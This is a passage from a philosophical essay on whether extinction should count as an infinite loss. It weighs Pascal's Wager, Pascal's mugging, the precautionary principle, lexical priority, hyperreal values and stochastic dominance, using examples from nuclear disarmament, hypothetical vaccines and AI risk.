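McMahan claimed only that disarmament was better than deterrence as the United States then practised it, not that it was the best policy or the only permissible one. He thought "minimal deterrence" had much to recommend it, at least as an interim policy. The United States would keep the smallest arsenal that could reliably deter a nuclear attack, and would use it to deter nothing else. A war fought with fewer weapons would be less likely to cause extinction, and the Soviet reaction to the cuts would provide evidence about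 how the Soviet Union would respond to complete disarmament.

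## How far does the argument share the faults of Pascal's Wager?

The coin-flip objection is only one of the objections that philosophers have raised to Pascal's Wager. Some of the others also apply to the infinite-loss argument, and some do not apply to it at all, because the two arguments have similar structures but support different actions.

### Two decision tables

Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to bet one way or the other. He first argued that those who bet on God have nothing to lose. He then imagined an opponent replying, "I may perhaps wager too much", since a religious life requires sacrifices even if there is no God. Pascal answered that whatever a believer gives up is finite, so any chance of the infinite reward of eternal happiness is worth more.

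The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Pascal's Wager in a table, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite values.

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The infinite-loss argument has a similar table. Here p is the probability that an act would cause extinction, a is the finite value of leaving things as they are, and b is the finite value of acting without causing extinction.

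| | The act would cause extinction (p) | The act would not (1 − p) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | a | a | a |
| Act | −∞ | b | −∞ |

Both arguments favour the top row, but for different reasons. Pascal's Wager favours wagering for God because doing so offers an infinite gain, whereas wagering against God offers only finite outcomes. The extinction argument favours refraining, which also has only finite outcomes, because acting risks an infinite loss (−∞). Neither result depends on the finite entries or on the size of p, as long as p is above zero.

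Some readers put an infinite loss in Pascal's table too. The philosopher Michael Martin took f₂ to be −∞, because it stands for damnation, which makes the bottom rows of the two tables match. Hájek and Jackson find this hard to reconcile with Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. They also mention several later arguments that rely entirely on an infinite loss. Anthony Kenny assigned a negative infinite value to worldwide nuclear war in 1985. Others wanted to ban DNA research because it might, however improbably, create a strain of bacteria that would wipe out humanity, which they considered infinitely bad.

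Several well-known objections to the Wager don't affect these arguments. One is that people cannot simply decide to believe something, but leaving a machine unbuilt is an action they can choose. William James suspected that God might not reward people who believe for the sake of the prize, and Voltaire found all the talk of winnings "a bit indecent and childish". But not building a machine prevents it from killing anyone, whatever people's motives.

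### Many gods and many catastrophes

The most famous objection to Pascal's Wager, that it ignores other possible gods, also applies to the extinction argument. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." Pascal's table has a single column for everything that might be true if the Catholic God does not exist, and critics say it needs many. J. L. Mackie suggested that the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunnis, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin might be the ones who are saved. James Cargile showed how easy it is to invent more candidates, since for every real number one can imagine a god who likes contemplating that number above all else.

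If even one possible god would give an infinite reward to people who reject Pascal's God, wagering against God also has infinite expected value. The reward could also come from something other than a god, such as the machines in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, which provide infinite pleasure to people whatever they believe. Martin imagined a "perverse master" who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. If the punishment is infinite, wagering for God could lead to either +∞ or −∞, so its expected value is undefined. Duncan writes in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that perhaps the most common view of the Wager is that this objection defeats it, but he disputes the objection's more ambitious version.

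The counterpart for catastrophes is a danger from the precaution itself. In the infinite-loss table, refraining is safe. If refraining might also lead to extinction, the table needs a third column, and −∞ appears in the top row as well. The nuclear rockets that might deflect an asteroid or accidentally kill everyone posed this kind of problem, and Manson argued in 2002 that it arises for every precaution.

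Manson was writing about the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to guard against serious harm than to wait for proof. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, he argued that every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage, how much we must know about the link between an activity and that damage, and a remedy. In the version he calls the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic, and the remedy is required if, for all anyone knows, the activity might cause it. Manson objected that, for all anyone knows, the remedy might cause a catastrophe too.

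His example was climate policy. Burning fossil fuels might cause a catastrophe, so the principle requires cutting emissions. But the cuts might cause a worldwide depression, which might bring to power militarist regimes that might start a nuclear war. Rendall adds some equally fanciful stories of rescue. For instance, if the United States tore up its climate commitments, benevolent aliens might be provoked into putting things right. If extinction is infinitely bad and rescue from it is infinitely good, then cutting emissions and not cutting them each carry some chance of an infinitely bad outcome and some chance of an infinitely good one.

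In *Pascal and decision theory* (2003), Jon Elster tells almost the same story as Manson. He asks readers to suppose that a plausible model of the atmosphere predicts extinction unless people drastically reduce their use of fossil fuels. It seems that no finite gain could justify carrying on. He then asks them to suppose that an equally respectable model of society predicts that the reduction would cause economic collapse, nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone. Because both dangers are plausible, the problem remains even if people ignore far-fetched possibilities like the one Manson used.

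In 2005, the philosopher Steve Clarke used the point against proposals to halt or restrict research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. He argued that a precautionary principle strong enough to justify serious restrictions leads to contradictory advice, while a version that avoids the contradiction is too weak to justify them. A possible example is Leben's suggestion that humanity may not survive other threats without superintelligent AI. Leben also points to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace between large states since 1945. If Waltz was right, abolishing the weapons might lead to some other terrible war.

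Clarke's dilemma is convincing when the principle applies to mere possibilities, but less so when people may compare probabilities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint, that strong precaution prohibits both regulating and not regulating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Alan Randall's reply that Sunstein assumes the risks of action and inaction are usually about equal. Case studies of past regulation suggest that they usually are not. Randall also held that a precaution should never raise the overall level of threat. This is good advice, but people have to estimate how likely each threat is to follow it.

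Under the catastrophe principle, the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough, so people can't weigh how probable it is. An infinite loss has the same effect, though the principle doesn't mention infinity. In both cases, a more outlandish danger counts for as much as a likelier one.

### Real dangers and invented ones

Not everyone regards a resemblance to Pascal's Wager as a fault. In *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, Haller considers models of global systems that predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue. The models are uncertain, and some people are unmoved by the claim that we have a duty to avoid catastrophe whatever we must give up to do so. Using arguments parallel to those of Pascal and James, Haller argues that self-interest gives these people good reason to take precautions even if the models don't convince them.

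This is partly right, since it can make sense to prepare for something that will probably not happen, as people do when they buy fire insurance. Rendall gives an example with no infinite values, in which a doctor is treating moderate acne. One drug will relieve it, while another has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. The second drug would probably work best, but the doctor should still prescribe the first.

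It is hard to take uncertain models seriously without also taking Manson's story seriously. Rendall answers that the evidence differs. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and have good reason to think that higher concentrations are more dangerous than lower ones. Nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that emission cuts are more likely than high emissions to end in nuclear war. For most actions, we have no more reason to fear acting than not acting.

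Defenders of the Wager make similar replies about rival gods. Jeff Jordan dismissed outlandish gods because no tradition supports them. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect God is a simpler hypothesis than the rivals, and therefore more probable. James Franklin claimed that the worldly Parisians Pascal was addressing around 1660 gave only Catholicism and atheism any probability. Paul Saka replied that they also knew about Judaism, Islam, ancient paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined further religions.

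Someone who holds that extinction is infinitely bad can't use the reply about evidence as it stands. High emissions and emission cuts would tie at −∞, like the two vaccines, even if one were much more dangerous than the other. Evidence could break the tie only by reducing the probability of the invented danger to exactly zero, which it hardly ever does.

A defender might ignore any danger for which the evidence falls below some threshold. Leben, for example, requires that a danger be plausible. Among writers on precaution, Stephen Gardiner would consider only "realistic" outcomes, and David Resnik only threats supported by scientific arguments. Resnik's test would still admit some tiny probabilities, because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a threat could be plausible even if we believe it almost certainly will not happen.

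The threshold does not help with Elster's example, in which both dangers have a plausible model behind them. It is also hard to set. Turner and Hartzell note that if the slightest indication of harm is enough, the principle applies to every risky activity. If the standard of evidence is too high, the principle no longer applies to cases of scientific uncertainty, the cases people wanted it for.

An infinite loss makes the choice of threshold even more awkward. Suppose the threshold is a probability of one in a million. A technology with a slightly lower chance of causing extinction would be acceptable for the sake of a small convenience. If a new measurement moved the estimate slightly above the threshold, no finite benefit could justify the technology, not even a cure for every disease. A threshold for a finite loss also creates a jump, but a much smaller one, because the loss still has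 limited weight when its probability is just above the threshold.

### Pascal's mugging

A finite loss allows evidence to count, but it does not remove every Pascalian difficulty. In Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, a man stops Pascal in a dark alley and demands his wallet. He has no weapon. Instead, he promises to use magic to give Pascal an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, who thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man will keep his promise. The expected gain is

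10¹⁸ × 1/10¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Every number here is finite. The trick works because the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make up for however low a probability Pascal gives to receiving it. A threat would work equally well. If someone claims that a harmless-looking experiment will prevent 10³⁰ future lives, a tiny credence in that claim is enough to make the expected loss enormous.

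One natural defence is that larger promises are less believable. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) continue Bostrom's story as a dialogue in which Pascal tries this. He puts the chance of receiving x promised days of bliss at one in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000), so the expected reward is less than a millionth of a day, however large x is. He also guesses that the chance of the mugger promising exactly x days is 1/2ˣ. The mugger answers that whenever he offers x days, 2ˣ colleagues are silently offering the same. The number of colleagues cancels the 1/2ˣ chance, and the expected rewards, summed over every x, grow without limit. Pascal could choose probabilities that shrink still faster, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

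Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" answer, based on the many-gods objection. In it, a stranger asks what would happen if Pascal refused the mugger. Perhaps one of the mugger's friends would reward him for refusing with 1,000 quadrillion happy days. This is absurd, but Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's own promise. The mugger mentioned a remote possible benefit of agreeing, but not the equally remote possible benefits of refusing. Once Pascal considers both, they cancel out, and he can decide on ordinary grounds whether to hand over his wallet.

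This answer doesn't require people to ignore probabilities merely because they are small. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal accepts that a single car journey has a slight chance of making the world worse through its emissions, and a slight chance of making it better. He should still count the risk, because the harm is more likely than the benefit. The same test explains a case that Hájek and Jackson take from Patrick Kaczmarek. A warlord has a medicine that could save millions of lives, and she will release it in exchange for your wallet, but only if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying seems reasonable even though snow is extremely unlikely. On Hiller and Hasan's view, this would be because keeping the wallet offers no matching chance that she will release the medicine.

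The weak point is the claim that the possibilities match. When the stake is 10¹⁸ days, a difference of one part in 10¹⁸ between two probabilities is worth a day in expected value. Hiller and Hasan reply that Pascal, given what he knows, has no reason to favour either side. They also argue that the mugger's behaviour counts against him, since a being with such powers would have little need to steal a wallet. That is a good reason to refuse this particular mugger, but Yudkowsky did not think this kind of answer resolved the puzzle.

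Rendall is also less confident that remote possibilities cancel. He adapts an example of Elster's, in which television broadcasts might attract visitors from space. The visitors could destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat, and it would be a strange coincidence if the two chances were exactly equal. Rendall thinks it rational to use even "a vague hunch" when we have nothing better. Asking whether to stop broadcasting seems absurd to him at first, but he refuses to dismiss the question, since the physicist Arthur Compton was right to consider a chance of about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But scientists could investigate the physics of that explosion, whereas nobody can investigate the intentions of imaginary aliens, so a hunch about them is too weak to guide policy.

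The many-muggers answer works only if the stakes are finite. Equal chances of gaining and losing 10¹⁸ days cancel and add nothing to an option's expected value, but equal chances of +∞ and −∞ leave the expected value undefined. So someone who treats the loss as infinite cannot set aside a far-fetched catastrophe by pointing to an equally far-fetched one on the other side.

### Is concern about AI a Pascal's Wager?

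People who compare concern about AI to Pascal's Wager usually mean that it combines an enormous stake with a negligible probability. The obvious reply is that the probabilities in the debate are mostly not negligible. The Metaculus forecast for AI, for example, is about 3%, roughly the chance of tossing five heads in a row. A 3% chance of losing about 8 billion lives is an expected loss of about 240 million, not counting people who have not yet been born.

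A critic may be right that 3% is far too high. But calling the concern a Pascal's Wager doesn't settle whether it is, and neither does pointing out that extinction probably won't happen.

The comparison is stronger when the probability is the chance that a particular action will make a difference. Suppose a donor can lower the extinction risk by only one part in a quadrillion. If we count 8 billion people, the donation saves an expected 0.000008 lives. If we also count 10²⁴ possible future people, it saves an expected billion. This resembles Pascal's mugging, because nearly all the value comes from multiplying a vast number by a minute one. The forecast of 3% does not answer this objection. A high risk of extinction weakens the donor's case if the danger persists, since it makes such a long future less likely.

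But a small individual contribution is not always Pascalian. Suppose that a research programme would reduce the risk from 3% to 2%, saving an expected 80 million of the people now alive. If the benefit is proportional to the money spent, a donor who pays for a millionth of the programme lowers the risk by only one in 100 million, but saves 80 expected lives. The donor's effect on the risk is tiny only because many people share the work. Whether the contribution is Pascalian depends on whether anyone has good grounds for thinking that the programme as a whole would succeed.

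### Infinity or small probabilities?

We can tell which faults come from infinity by keeping the infinite loss and making the probability large. Suppose that building a certain AI system has a 50% chance of causing extinction, and not building it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing so by leaving humanity without protection from some other threat. A 50% chance is far from the tiny probabilities associated with Pascal's Wager. Yet if extinction is infinitely bad, both options have an expected value of −∞, and the argument cannot explain why anyone should refrain from building the system. Better evidence that the danger is real therefore does not remove the faults that come from infinity: unequal risks tie, a single far-fetched rival possibility can undermine the argument, and opposite dangers do not cancel out.

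If the loss is finite but its probability is minute, the options can be ranked again. However, the ranking may depend on whether a probability is one in 10¹⁸ or one in 10²⁰, which nobody can judge. It may also favour whoever tells the story with the largest stake. These faults come from small probabilities and vast stakes, and they affect anyone who compares expected values without limiting them in some way, whether or not that person believes in infinite losses.

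The infinite-loss argument always has the first set of faults, but it has the second only when the danger is far-fetched. Rössler's black hole was far-fetched, so an argument for closing the collider because of it would have been Pascalian even if the loss were finite. McMahan, by contrast, could cite evidence that the danger of nuclear war in the 1980s was serious, such as the frequent false alarms.

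## Can infinite badness be kept while still ranking smaller risks above larger ones?

Many people who consider the two vaccines will want to say both that extinction is infinitely bad and that a 0.1% chance of it is better than a 10% chance. With ordinary infinity they can't, because both options have an expected value of −∞. Defenders of Pascal's Wager similarly want to say that a 0.9 chance of an infinite good is better than a 0.1 chance, an example Hájek and Jackson credit to Jackson and Rogers. If the 0.9 chance is better, the infinity must be of a kind that shrinks when multiplied by a smaller probability.

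Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why someone might use an infinite value. Some people believe that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. If every headache adds the same amount of badness, that belief fits on a single scale only if death is infinitely bad. Smith proposes using more than one scale instead.

### Comparing extinction probabilities first

In a ranking with lexical priority, one consideration comes first and the others only break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. For extinction, this means choosing the option with the lowest extinction risk and considering other benefits and drawbacks only when the risks are equal.

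Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, examines an exact version of this rule, whose defenders include Daniel Steel and Paul Bartha. Every outcome receives two numbers. The first is −1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. One works out the expected value of each number separately and looks at the second only if the options tie on the first. Since the first number is always −1 or 0, its expected value is simply the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign. If survival has an ordinary value of 100 and extinction an ordinary value of 0, the vaccines score

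A: (−0.1, 90)

B: (−0.001, 99.9).

B ranks above A on the first number, and would still do so if A made the survivors a million times better off. Making neither vaccine ranks last if it would lead to certain extinction, because its first number is −1. A vaccine C that had the same 0.1% risk as B but also prevented colds would rank above B on the second number.

This calculation uses only finite numbers and has no undefined sums. "Infinitely bad" now describes the ranking, in which no gain on the second number can make up for a loss on the first. Building the nuclear rockets scores −0.000000001 on the first number and not building them scores −0.001, so the government should build them.

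However, the rule needs to specify a date by which extinction would have to occur to count. If humanity is certain to die out eventually, as present physics suggests, the probability of extinction is 100% for every option. All options then score −1 on the first number, and only ordinary benefits distinguish them. The rule could instead count only extinction within the next century, but it would then favour an option with a slightly lower risk this century even if that option made extinction almost certain in the next.

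### The longest expected time to doomsday

Nelson avoids choosing a date by asking how long each policy can be expected to keep humanity going. In both of the worlds he compares, armed and disarmed, conventional wars happen at random at an average rate of λ₁ a year, and nuclear catastrophes at a rate of λ₂. Each war costs C₁ and each nuclear catastrophe C₂. If the rates are constant and the future is discounted at a rate of γ a year, the total expected loss is

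(C₁λ₁ + C₂λ₂)/γ.

When both costs are finite, we can calculate this total for each policy and choose the policy with the smaller total. When C₂ is infinite, the formula cannot rank the policies unless λ₂ is zero under one of them. Nelson warns against assuming that λ₂ would be zero after disarmament, since a state might secretly keep or rebuild a few weapons.

His solution is to prefer the policy with the longer expected time to "doomsday" or, if the times are equal, the one with the smaller discounted loss from conventional war. If doomsday has a constant annual rate of λ₂, the expected time is 1/λ₂ years. If vaccines A and B left people facing risks of 10% and 0.1% every year, the expected times would be about 10 years and 1,000 years. If the risks arise only once and survivors can expect another T years, the expected times are 0.9T and 0.999T, so B ranks higher in both cases.

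For disarmament, Nelson adds the danger of the transition itself. When only a few weapons are left in the world, a state that still has some may be more tempted to use them. Let Λ₀ be the probability that disarming causes a nuclear catastrophe, and suppose for simplicity that disarmament happens all at once. Disarming gives the longer expected time if

1/λ₂(armed) < (1 − Λ₀)/λ₂(disarmed).

The left side is the expected number of years before catastrophe in an armed world. The right side is the expected number in a disarmed world, multiplied by the chance of reaching that world safely. For example, suppose the rate of nuclear catastrophe is 1% a year in an armed world and 0.2% in a disarmed one, and that disarming has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Staying armed gives 100 years and disarming gives 0.9 × 500 = 450, so disarming is better.

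Disarming would still be better if the transition had a 79% chance of ending in catastrophe, because 0.21 × 500 is 105. Few campaigners for disarmament would accept those odds, and Schell could hardly have accepted them, since he thought that people have no right to gamble with extinction.

Counting a nuclear catastrophe as an infinite loss also makes much of the usual debate about nuclear weapons irrelevant, except to break ties. With finite losses, it matters whether the weapons prevent conventional wars or make them less destructive. Nelson cites a 1984 study by Kugler that found no evidence that they had kept the peace between the major nuclear powers. He also cites articles from 2009 which found that nuclear states fight as often as others, but that their conflicts are shorter and less intense.

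Nelson considers two other rules for infinite losses. One is to minimise the highest risk that people face at any time, and the other is to minimise the risk in the long run. The table applies all three rules to the same illustrative figures.

| Rule | Staying armed | Disarming | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest expected time | 100 years | 450 years | Disarming |
| Lowest peak risk | 1% a year | 10% at once | Staying armed |
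| Lowest long-run risk | 1% a year | 0.2% a year | Disarming |

The peak-risk rule allows every generation to put off disarmament. Under the long-run rule, the danger of the transition does not count, however large it is, and the present generation has to bear it. Nelson concludes that people's views on disarmament partly reflect how much weight they give to future generations.

Comparing the risks up to a fixed date produces a similar disagreement, because the ranking depends on the date chosen. On these figures, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe within ten years is about 9.5% if the world stays armed and 11.8% if it disarms. Within fifty years, the chance is about 39% if it stays armed and 19% if it disarms. Someone who puts extinction first must therefore still decide how to compare an early risk with a later one.

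Maximising expected time seems the most reasonable of these approaches, but it can bring back the original problem. If the survivors of either vaccine had an infinite expected lifetime, the expected times would be 0.9 × ∞ and 0.999 × ∞, which are equal. This is a problem for people who consider extinction infinitely bad because it would cut off an endless future, since any chance of humanity lasting forever makes its expected lifetime infinite.

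Because Nelson assumes constant rates, the expected time is finite, so he can't use an endless future to justify an infinite C₂. He refers instead to an argument, attributed to Parfit, that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. This is a good reason to consider extinction far worse than other disasters, but not infinitely worse. Also, not every nuclear war would cause extinction. Nelson quotes Richard Posner's estimate that a thousand Hiroshima-sized bombs might kill about 150 million people, or roughly 2.5% of the world's population.

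### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Another way to rank the vaccines is to use a number system with more than one infinity. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses the hyperreals, which add infinitely large and infinitely small numbers to the ordinary ones. Mathematicians can build each hyperreal from an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The number 5 corresponds to 5, 5, 5, …, and an infinite number called ω corresponds to 1, 2, 3, …, which eventually passes every finite number. Half of ω corresponds to ½, 1, 1½, …, which is smaller at every step, so ω/2 is less than ω. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, … corresponds to 1/ω, an infinitesimal, which is above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

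The usual rules of arithmetic still hold. Adding 5 to ω gives a larger number, and subtracting ω from the result gives 5. An endless future with one unit of welfare every year is worth 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, and one with two units every year is worth 2ω. If survivors have a future worth ω and extinction is worth 0, the vaccines have expected values of

A: 0.9ω

B: 0.999ω.

B is better by 0.099ω, which is infinite. If survival is worth 100 and extinction −ω, B is better by 0.099ω + 9.9, so moving the zero point no longer changes which vaccine is better. An act with a 2% chance of gaining ω and a 1% chance of losing it has an expected value of 0.01ω instead of an undefined one. Ord uses the same arithmetic to answer Hájek's objection to Pascal's Wager, since it makes a one-in-a-million chance of taking the Wager worth only a millionth as much as taking it.

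Ord's method also distinguishes between kinds of infinite future. In the example of the constant but unknown risk, Ord calculates that humanity's expected lifetime is about log ω years, where log is the natural logarithm. This is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a truly endless future would be worth more.

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that conscious beings might live forever on a finite supply of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Ord thinks this future may also be worth only about log ω, because the active periods become ever rarer.

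Some totals depend on an arbitrary choice in how one constructs the hyperreals. If the values of successive years are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the total is either (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2, and no fact about the future determines which. Ord treats the sign of such a total as indeterminate. This leaves open whether extinction would be a loss if the future would otherwise swing between ever greater happiness and ever greater misery.

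The method also works by adding up infinitely many finite parts. That suits an endless series of good lives, but Ord says it does not show how to value something indivisible that is infinitely valuable. People who think humanity has a worth that can't be traded for anything else would have to choose a number themselves. They could use −ω, −2ω or −ω² for extinction. Each would rank B above A, but they could lead to different decisions when extinction is weighed against some other infinite loss.

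Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* also uses infinite values, but ignores any difference that is infinitesimal compared with the larger value. B still ranks above A, because the difference between them, 0.099ω, is about a tenth of B's value, 0.999ω. But vaccine C, which has the same risk as B and also prevents colds, ranks no higher than B, because the extra benefit is infinitesimal compared with 0.999ω.

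Lehmann defends this kind of indifference with the example of a lottery for a week in Hawaii. A buyer who thinks only of the holiday may reasonably not care whether the losers get a free magazine. But in decisions about extinction, such indifference would have the absurd result that, as long as survival is worth ω, nobody would have a reason to cure malaria unless doing so also changed the extinction risk. The lexical rule and Ord's method both avoid this because they count finite benefits when the risks are equal.

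### Stochastic dominance

One can also rank the vaccines by stochastic dominance, which doesn't require multiplying values by probabilities. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Both vaccines are certain to lead to something at least as good as extinction, but B gives a 99.9% chance of survival and A only 90%. B therefore dominates A, whether extinction has a value of −∞ or −5.

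Tarsney proposes that people should reject an option if another dominates it, and may otherwise choose as they like. If two options carry the same chance of extinction, the comparison depends on everything else, so C dominates B. The rule can also compare options that offer both infinite gains and infinite losses. In one of Tarsney's cases, the first option has a 9% chance of an infinite loss and a 1% chance of an infinite gain, while the second has a 1% chance of the loss and a 9% chance of the gain. Otherwise, both are worth 9. The second option dominates the first, even though the expected values of both are undefined.

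The rule no longer ranks the safer option higher if that option leaves survivors slightly worse off. Suppose that A's survivors would be at 101 instead of 100. A now has a 90% chance of reaching 101 and B has no chance, so neither dominates. Taken alone, the rule would let people gain a single unit of value by accepting a 10% chance of extinction instead of a 0.1% chance.

Tarsney answers that people are also uncertain how much value the world contains apart from the results of their choice. The total might reach any given level because things have gone well elsewhere, for example on distant planets. When this background uncertainty is large, the difference between 100 and 101 matters much less than the difference between a 90% and a 99.9% chance of survival, so B may dominate again.

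In one of Tarsney's examples, the background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1,000 units. This distribution has a sharp peak and tails that shrink exponentially. In this case, a person must give up about 10 units for a 1% chance of an infinite gain, and may give up more but does not have to. By the same reasoning, they must choose B unless A's survivors would gain more than about 104 units, which would more than double the value of survival. But they would have to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss only if doing so meant giving up less than about a billionth of a unit.

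These are small sacrifices to avoid an infinite loss. When the probability is small, they are close to what someone would give up to avoid a finite loss of 1,000 units. Tarsney's rule therefore avoids Pascalian demands, but people who consider extinction infinitely bad will probably think it requires far too little.

### From no risk to no unnecessary risk

All of these repairs favour vaccine B, so none of them supports the original conclusion that nobody may ever take an extinction risk. The lexical rule, Nelson's rule and Ord's method imply only that people should not take more risk than they must. Stochastic dominance can even allow people to take an extra risk in return for a large enough benefit.

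Under the lexical rule, an opponent of a dangerous technology has to compare the extinction risks with and without it, as McMahan did for nuclear deterrence. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Under the original argument, that chance was enough to forbid it. The lexical rule forbids the machine if total extinction risk would be lower without it, but requires building it if it would reduce other extinction risks by more than one in a million.

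### Giving up continuity

The lexical rule and Ord's method still keep the original argument's claim that no finite benefit can justify any ordinary increase in extinction risk. This claim conflicts with continuity, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. According to continuity, for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as good as the middling one.

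Hájek and Jackson explain the continuity axiom by imagining a dial that controls the probabilities in a gamble between a good outcome and a bad one. The good outcome might be a cure for every disease, the bad outcome extinction, and the middling outcome life as it is, with no extinction risk. When the dial is set to certain extinction, life as it is seems far better than the gamble. Continuity requires that somewhere between certain extinction and a certain cure, the gamble and life as it is are equally good. Under the lexical rule there is no such setting, because the gamble is worse even when the chance of extinction is one in a trillion, and becomes better only when the chance reaches zero.

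Ord suggests either giving up continuity or allowing infinitesimal probabilities. If the cure is worth 1,000 units and extinction is worth −ω, where ω is infinite, the gamble and life as it is are equally good when the chance of extinction is about 1,000/ω. But every ordinary probability above zero is larger than that, so the suggestion would not help anyone deciding about a risk of one in a trillion.

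People can reject continuity without contradicting themselves. Stefánsson notes that the lexical rule satisfies all the other standard axioms. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, describes a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery will lead either to a long, happy life or to immediate death. Some patients might want it however small its chance of success, and Lehmann argues that nobody can dismiss this preference outright as irrational.

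That seems right, but this patient has only a few weeks to lose. A closer comparison would be a healthy person who refuses every benefit that brings the slightest extra chance of death. That person could not take a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, though Smith points out that many of us would happily do so.

For extinction, the consequences are harder to accept. Suppose one programme would cure every disease and leave the extinction risk at 0.1%. A second would cure no diseases but would lower the risk by one in a trillion, to 0.0999999999%. The lexical rule ranks the second programme higher, and so does Ord's method if survival is worth ω. That programme would save an expected 0.008 lives among the 8 billion people now alive. Someone who expects an enormous but finite future population might also choose it, but only if that population were large enough to outweigh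 the cure.

Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical in this sense, and notes that similar problems arise with very large finite values. His best guess is that there are limits to how much morality can demand. If so, lowering the risk might be better than curing every disease, but curing every disease would still be permissible. This is a sensible response, but it abandons the claim that taking the greater risk is impermissible.

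Stefánsson raises a similar difficulty about the Large Hadron Collider. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced similar collisions many times, and courts rejected attempts to stop the machine. Stefánsson thinks the courts were right, but suggests that the critics' arguments should still have made a disaster seem very slightly more likely. Under the lexical rule, even that small increase would have required CERN to abandon the experiment, however useful it might be.

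Stefánsson finds it implausible that such a small difference matters so much. He assumes that extinction is finitely bad, so a defender who thinks it infinitely bad can deny that the difference is small. The lexical rule by itself gives no reason to think so.

The tie-breaker would almost never apply, because any two acts probably lead to at least slightly different extinction risks. Someone who strictly followed the rule would have to choose a breakfast, a career or a health policy based on differences that nobody can measure.

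Ignoring the smallest differences creates another problem. Suppose we treat two risks as equal when they differ by less than one in a billion. Compared with plan X, plan Y adds 0.6 billionths to the extinction risk and makes people a little richer. Plan Z adds another 0.6 billionths and makes them richer still. We should choose Y over X and Z over Y, because each pair counts as equal in risk. But we should choose X over Z, because the two increases total 1.2 billionths. Whichever plan we choose, another is better. Stefánsson constructs similar cycles for versions of the rule that ignore very small risks, and those versions have other problems too.

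The rule also gives surprisingly little weight to disasters that fall just short of extinction. Imagine a policy with a 50% chance of killing all but a few million people, who would certainly recover. If its extinction risk were lower than that of a peaceful alternative by one in a trillion, the rule would rank it higher. Stefánsson allows that extinction may differ in kind from near-extinction, but even someone who agrees can think that billions of deaths matter more than a one-in-a-trillion difference in extinction risk.

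### Can lexical priority be reasonable?

Ng considered all lexical orderings irrational. To answer people who put present welfare ahead of future welfare, Ng described a starving man who would trade a fraction of a grain of rice for trinkets, but never the whole bowl. The example applies equally to people who put survival ahead of everything else. Refusing to trade humanity's existence for a cure for every disease is like refusing to sell the whole bowl, but refusing an extra one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction for the same cure is like refusing to part with the fraction of a grain.

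A defender of lexical priority can reply that the two cases differ, because a man who sells a fraction of a grain still has nearly all his rice, while people who take a small risk of extinction may lose everything. This is true, but it shows only that the worst result is much worse in the extinction case, not why the probability of that result should stop mattering.

The better reply is a practical one that Stefánsson attributes to Steel and Bartha. They suggest that even if lexical priority is not quite right in theory, it may be a "sufficiently good approximation" that leads to better decisions than a model requiring exact probabilities. When experts cannot agree on how probable or how bad a catastrophe would be, a detailed calculation may give a false impression of accuracy. Stefánsson accepts that this may often justify using the rule. Ng also allowed that lexical priority could be an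 acceptable approximation when one consideration is enormously more important than another.

This reply works well for the two vaccines. If one option has a 10% extinction risk and another has a 0.1% risk, people can usually choose the safer one without working out the value of anything else. It works much less well when the risks are nearly equal and the other benefits are large. Nelson acknowledges that it is tempting to accept a somewhat shorter expected time before doomsday in exchange for smaller losses from other causes, especially when both expected times are much longer than a human life and differ by less than the uncertainty in either. Anyone who makes this trade no longer treats extinction as infinitely bad, and has to decide how much extra risk a given benefit is worth.

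## How much extinction risk is acceptable if the loss is finite?

Extinction is a finite loss if growth has physical limits and humanity always faces some risk of dying out. If the loss is finite, we can calculate how much extinction risk is worth accepting for a given benefit.

### The threshold

Suppose that an act brings a benefit B if humanity survives, and that extinction would cost L. Let p be the total extinction risk if people go ahead, and q the background risk if they refrain. If survival without the benefit counts as zero, the expected values are

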